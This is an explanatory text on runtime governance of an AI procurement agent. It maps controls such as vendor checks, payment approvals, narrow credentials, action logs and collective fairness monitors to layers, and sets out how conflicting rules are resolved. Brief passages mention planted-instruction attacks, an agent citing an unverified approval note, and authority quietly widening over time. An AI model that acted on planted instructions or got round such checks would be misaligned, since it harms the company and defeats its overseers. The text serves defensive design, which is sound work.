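The method starts by separating four things that people often confuse. A governance objective is a goal, such as keeping spending under control. A technical control is a mechanism that serves the goal, such as an approval step. Runtime enforcement consists of the technical controls that can stop or change an action while the agent is running. Assurance evidence shows whether a control existed and worked. For example, a log of every payment provides evidence about spending but doesn't stop the agent from overspending.

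### From an aim to a rule with an owner

Koch's first step is to state the aim, which may come from a standard, a regulation or the company's own policy. The second step is to rewrite it as a tuple, meaning a fixed list of parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

The third column below follows Koch's example. The fourth applies the same form to the company's approval limit.

| Symbol | Part | Approved vendors | Large orders |
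|---|---|---|---|
| a | Actor | The procurement agent | The procurement agent |
| x | Action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| r | Resource | The vendor's record | The purchasing budget |
| φ | Condition | The vendor is on the approved list | The vendor's total for the day exceeds EUR 5,000 |
| δ | Decision | Allow, or deny if the condition fails | Ask a person |
| ε | Evidence | A signed record of the decision | The approval, the approver's identity and the time |
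| o | Owner | Purchasing department | Finance director |

The decision can also be to rewrite the action or only to log it. Filling in the tuple shows when a requirement is vague. If the requirement is to treat suppliers fairly, the actor and the action are easy to name, but nobody can fill in the condition without first deciding what counts as fair.

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a similar format. Each rule has a subject, action, resource, condition and effect, and can list the evidence it requires. Each card names one owner for all its rules, whereas Koch wants an owner for every control. Koch's version suits the procurement company better because the finance director owns the spending limit and the purchasing department owns the vendor list.

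The third step is to score how well software could enforce the rule at runtime. The fourth is to assign the rule to one or more of Koch's four layers. Governance objectives and design-time constraints are set before the agent runs, runtime mediation applies to each action, and assurance feedback checks the results. In the five-layer arrangement, design-time constraints mostly belong to the cybersecurity baseline, and assurance consists of records and reviews that every layer uses. The last step is to confirm that the control has an owner and evidence that someone can inspect.

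### What makes a rule suitable for runtime

Koch's scoring uses six criteria. One is timing of harm, meaning whether the company has to prevent the harm or can assess it afterwards. A payment to a fraudster has to be stopped in advance, while an agent's preference for large suppliers may show up only after a year of orders. A closely related criterion is reversibility, which the company has already considered when sorting actions into tiers. The harder a mistake is to undo, the stronger the case for checking the action first.

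Observability means that the necessary facts are available to software before the action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look normal and that the user requested, but that break company policy because of a fact that isn't available to the model. For instance, a user may forget that a document is restricted and ask the agent to share it. The policy engine may still be able to look up the restriction, so a company should judge observability by the facts the engine can look up rather than those the agent has read.

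A policy is determinate if someone can write it as a precise rule. "Orders above EUR 5,000 need approval" is determinate, but "pay a reasonable price" is not. Precise rules are also quick to check. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks that take microseconds and never call a language model. For comparison, the paper tested its own version of PolicyGuard, which has a model read the whole dialogue before every change, and found that it made simulated airline tasks take 74% longer on average.

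How much judgement a rule requires is a separate criterion, because a precise rule can still be a bad substitute for judgement. For example, software could easily reject every job applicant with a two-year career break, but deciding whether a particular break should count against someone requires considering that person individually.

The last criterion is clarity of evidence: whether the company can log what the control did and attribute the result to it. A blocked order leaves a clear record, but it is much harder to show that a general instruction to negotiate politely had any effect.

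Koch calls the criteria heuristic and gives them no weights or pass mark, so it is unclear what to do when they conflict. For example, sending a message that might reveal a rival's price is irreversible and the message has to be checked first, but a person may be needed to judge whether it reveals the price. Koch defaults to asking a person when a decision is ambiguous or high-impact. The company already divides this requirement between the engine, which follows a precise rule and holds every message addressed to a vendor, and a person, who decides whether the wording is acceptable.

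In a follow-up paper, Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, replaced the six scores with four yes-or-no questions:

- Can software observe the event before or at the moment of action?
- Is the rule clear enough to automate?
- Can the software intervene early enough without defeating the task?
- Can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

A requirement belongs at runtime if the first three answers are yes. If any of them is no but the evidence can be reconstructed, the company should rely mainly on audit. This version keeps a high total score from hiding a fatal weakness, because a rule that does well on five criteria is still useless if the engine can't access the fact it depends on. But the questions don't cover how bad the harm would be or whether anyone could undo it, so the test can show that a runtime check is possible but not that it is worth building.

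### The procurement agent's five requirements

Koch applies the method to five requirements.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime | Where Koch puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, and a runtime check before each order |
| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | High | A runtime approval step |
| The agent can access only the systems it needs for purchasing | High to medium | Narrow credentials at design time, and runtime authorisation of particular actions |
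| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | The design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every action that changes something can be attributed and replayed | Medium to high | Runtime recording, with storage and replay afterwards |

The vendor list is the clearest case for a runtime check. The harm comes from sending the order, the vendor number is available beforehand, and the vendor is either on the list or not. Koch still doesn't rely on the runtime check alone. The list is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and narrow credentials, because there are fewer ways to place an order.

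The company has to choose the ranking factors and their weights before the agent runs. Staff then audit the results periodically, give suppliers explanations in a standard form, and keep a register of exceptions. A supplier that objects can have a person review its case.

Parts of fairness can be enforced at runtime, however. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a website where two companies bid equally for advertising space. Each should get half the placements, but the website tolerates 40% to 60%. A simple program would step in only when the next decision was about to break the limit. If company A had received 40 of the first 100 placements, the program would give it the next one, because losing it would reduce A's share to 39.6%. Cano and colleagues' program instead overrides decisions at random, more often as the share moves away from its target.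 They prove that it can keep the share within the tolerated range with high probability and bring it to the target in the long run.

The procurement company could use a similar program to control the share of orders that go to small suppliers. Someone would first have to decide that this share is the right measure of fairness, which it may not be if small suppliers make worse offers. Koch warns that turning a broad aim into a rule can narrow it into a misleading shortcut. A supplier that lost an order to a random override would be entitled to an explanation, and the program's random choice would be a poor one. The share might still be useful as a warning to the people reviewing the rankings, even if it shouldn't decide who gets an order.

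Koch has not tested the method on a deployed agent. The questions in Koch and Wellbrock's follow-up paper lead to much the same placements, but this is weak confirmation because the papers share an author and an example. Koch and Wellbrock call for a test of whether different people applying the questions reach the same answers. People may well disagree, given how often Waghmare and Sufi's review of tool classifications differed from their first draft.

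### Twelve controls for consequential actions

The table below extends the method to twelve controls. The first five are Koch's requirements, fitted to the five layers. An asterisk marks a placement that is inferred rather than taken from Koch. Most of the owners and warning signs are also inferred.

| Control | Main layer | Supporting layers | Owner | Sign that it is in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
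| Approved vendors only | Runtime enforcement | Baseline restricts the directory | Head of purchasing | An order goes to a vendor that has already lost its approval |
| Approval above EUR 5,000 | Runtime enforcement | Management sets the limit | Finance director | The limit appears only in the system prompt |
| Access to purchasing systems only | Cybersecurity baseline | Runtime checks each call | Security team | The engine keeps having to block attempts to open payroll records |
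| Fair supplier ranking | Management system | Audits and human review; runtime records the reasons | Head of purchasing, with an outside reviewer | A score settles every case and nobody can explain it |
| Complete action records | Runtime enforcement | Baseline protects the storage | Platform team | Staff have to ask the agent what it did |
| Daily payment cap* | Runtime enforcement | Management sets the cap | Finance director | Each task keeps its own total |
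| No changes to vendors' bank details* | Cybersecurity baseline | Runtime denies any attempt | Security team | The agent has the tool and an instruction not to use it |
| Detecting planted instructions* | Guardrails | Baseline and runtime limit the damage | Product team | One missed attack is enough to move money |
| Keeping rivals' prices confidential* | Runtime enforcement | Guardrails flag suspicious wording; a person reviews it | Head of purchasing | A list of forbidden words is the only check |
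| Deciding whether a new use is high-risk* | Legal duties | Management withholds deployment until the decision | Legal staff | An engineer picks the answer while setting up the agent |
| Backups of order records* | Cybersecurity baseline | Runtime holds deletions | Security team | The agent's credential can also delete the backup |
| What happens if the engine fails* | Management system | Runtime applies the choice | The agent's named owner | Nobody knows until the first failure |

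Koch and Wellbrock describe an agent that reads an outdated vendor record and sends a normal-looking order to an unapproved vendor. The company had a vendor check, but nothing required it to run when the agent sent the order. In another case, the agent waits for approval as it should, but the record doesn't show who approved the order or what they knew. The purchase may be fine, but nobody can prove it later. In a third case, a rule blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one the company needs in an emergency, so it is too broad for the engine to apply without an exception process.

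A control in the right layer can still take the wrong form. When an agent needs a tool that can do more than the task requires, Safin and Balta recommend tool fencing, in which the tool itself rejects certain targets or values regardless of the model's output. They also distinguish a checkpoint, where the agent always stops for a person, from an escalation, where it stops only in doubtful cases. In their example of a public body that sends incoming documents to departments, the designers dropped the checkpoint once the classifier was accurate enough. An expert now sees only documents that fall below a set confidence level. This works when colleagues can return a misdirected document. It would be a poor way to approve large payments, because a classifier can assign high confidence to a forged invoice.

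### When rules conflict

Suppose the purchasing department has approved a vendor, and a new sanctions law then prohibits the company from paying it. The approval and the law both apply to the next invoice. Four rules of precedence would settle most conflicts like this. The set is an inference, though parts of it appear in existing systems and proposals.

A legal prohibition overrides a business permission. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, criticise engines that resolve conflicts by rule order or priority number. With either method, the answer to a legal question could depend on where someone placed a rule. The policy language Cedar always lets a prohibition override a permission, which gives the right answer for the sanctioned vendor even though the engine doesn't distinguish legal rules from business rules.

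The law can also require something that the company prohibits. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an organisation that bans exporting any dataset but has to hand one over under a subpoena. Their prototype lets rule writers specify that one rule overrides another, and a higher authority can control that choice. A single exception may be simpler to write into the ban itself. Two legal duties can also conflict, for instance if one requires the company to keep hiring logs and another requires it to delete applicants' personal data. Legal staff have to resolve such a conflict before anyone writes a rule for the engine.

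When two limits of the same kind differ, the agent must follow the stricter one. If the company allows orders up to EUR 5,000 without approval and the IT department allows only EUR 3,000, the agent needs approval for any IT order above EUR 3,000. A limit per order and a limit per day are different kinds, so the agent must follow both.

No lower layer may widen the authority granted above it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies this rule to agents that delegate work. Each agent gets only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain also holds. Suppose the procurement agent may place orders up to EUR 5,000 and pay invoices, and it asks a second agent to place an order of up to EUR 2,000. The second agent's own settings allow orders up to EUR 10,000 and changes to bank details, but for this task the second agent can only place an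 order of up to EUR 2,000. The paper's test program enforced this rule in every trial, though the test covered only the core of the policy engine and not a live agent.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) adds a final step after the earlier ones have granted an agent its permissions. This step removes any permissions that would be dangerous in combination, and nothing written in the task can influence it. It would suit an agent that rarely needs such permissions together. The procurement agent has to both read contracts and write to vendors, so the company can't remove either permission.

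An agent's authority can also widen without anyone breaking a rule. Joshi and colleagues describe how financial firms gradually relax an agent's confirmation requirements and raise its limits, until a cautious pilot project has the powers of a high-risk system and nobody can say who decided this. They would let only a higher authority change those limits. They say there is still no settled way for departments to add their own rules without overriding the company's.

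Every exception needs a named owner and an expiry date. Mavračić requires each one to include the approver, a justification and a time limit. Joshi and colleagues would also have the engine check that the approval comes from an authority named in the policy, so that an agent can't use a note saying "approved by finance" as proof. Their prototype only simulates that check so far.

An exception should suspend one rule and leave the others in force. Suppose the finance director lets the agent buy a spare part for EUR 6,500 from an unlisted vendor until Friday. The vendor rule no longer blocks the order, but a person still has to approve the amount, and the order is still illegal if the vendor is under sanctions. On Saturday the engine automatically blocks the vendor again.

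### When every local check passes

Even if every control is in the right layer and no rules conflict, the overall result can be unacceptable. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulated this with 200 programs that decide on loans. The two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but members of one group had short credit histories, so estimates of their creditworthiness were less certain.

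Their argument uses a scoring rule in which each program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

At a caution of 0.3, an applicant with an estimate of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.51, while one with the same estimate but an uncertainty of 0.65 scores about 0.41. If the pass mark is 0.50, only the first gets the loan. The local check tested whether applicants with the same score received the same decision, and every program passed every time.

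Over 400 steps, the programs became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, averaged over 20 runs, without any violation of the local check. The researchers had set the acceptable gap at 5 points. When they added a monitor that watched all the programs' approval rates together, restricted some programs when the gap grew too large and corrected their decisions, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

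The result shows that passing local checks doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. It is less convincing as evidence that only a collective monitor could find the harm. All the programs penalised uncertainty, so comparing the two groups' approval rates within a single program would probably have revealed the problem too. The local check missed it because it examined scores that already included the penalty. The monitor also received perfect, immediate measurements of the gap, and the study didn't estimate what the corrections would cost a lender. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, say the simulation doesn't estimate effects in real lending, and it used no language models.

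A collective monitor is more clearly necessary when each agent makes few decisions. Suppose the procurement company has thirty offices, each with its own agent that chooses a long-term supplier twice a year. Every agent marks down vendors with a short delivery record, and each choice looks sensible. Two decisions are too few to show a pattern in any one office, but all sixty together might show that new suppliers almost never win.

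Someone has to be responsible for that total. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues use an arrangement common in banking, in which the business runs the agents and is accountable for customer outcomes, a separate risk function sets policy and questions the figures, and internal audit checks both. In the procurement company, the offices would run their agents and someone outside purchasing would monitor the combined results.

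That person could also look for changes in the agents' usual behaviour before any limit is broken. In a second simulation, the researchers compared the agents' mix of actions with the expected mix. The median warning came 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. However, they had designed the simulation so that harmless actions shifted first, which favours this method. Real agents may take a prohibited action without that earlier shift.

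### How much governance belongs at runtime

Kaptein and colleagues regard runtime evaluation as the general case of governance. Their policy function includes access control as a special case, but it can also depend on earlier steps and other agents' actions. They are clearly right about rules that depend on earlier steps, such as holding a message to a vendor once the agent has read a rival's contract.

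The function could even cover the lending example, because the shared facts could include the approval rates of all the programs. But writing "the probability that this ranking is unfair" as a function doesn't tell anyone how to calculate it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that people can construct useful policies. Three of their eight example policies depend only on how the agent is registered, such as whether it has a documented purpose, so an engine can check those once, before the agent starts work.

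Koch treats runtime enforcement as one layer, reserved for rules that are observable, precise and urgent. This view is more useful than Kaptein and colleagues' for deciding where to put a control, because it focuses on whether the check can work. It also discourages companies from giving an agent broad access and trusting the enforcement engine to catch every misuse. The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, since Kaptein and colleagues also want companies to keep access control, prompts and other guardrails.

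The available tests mostly concern precise rules, which both sides would enforce at runtime. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that simple checks before an action can raise the share of tasks an agent completes by preventing errors it couldn't later repair. This supports using runtime checks where they fit, but provides little evidence about vague requirements. Koch and Wellbrock predict that observable, precise and urgent rules will benefit more from runtime checks than from prompt instructions, but they leave that prediction for others to test.

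One risk of Koch's view is that a company may label a requirement "human judgement" and then do nothing more about it. The procurement company can avoid this by having the engine block any long-term supplier choice that lacks a recorded reason, and having someone outside purchasing review the reasons and results every quarter. If the reviewer finds that new suppliers never reach the shortlist, management could require every shortlist to include at least one. Software can check that rule before each choice, while people continue to judge whether the rankings are fair.
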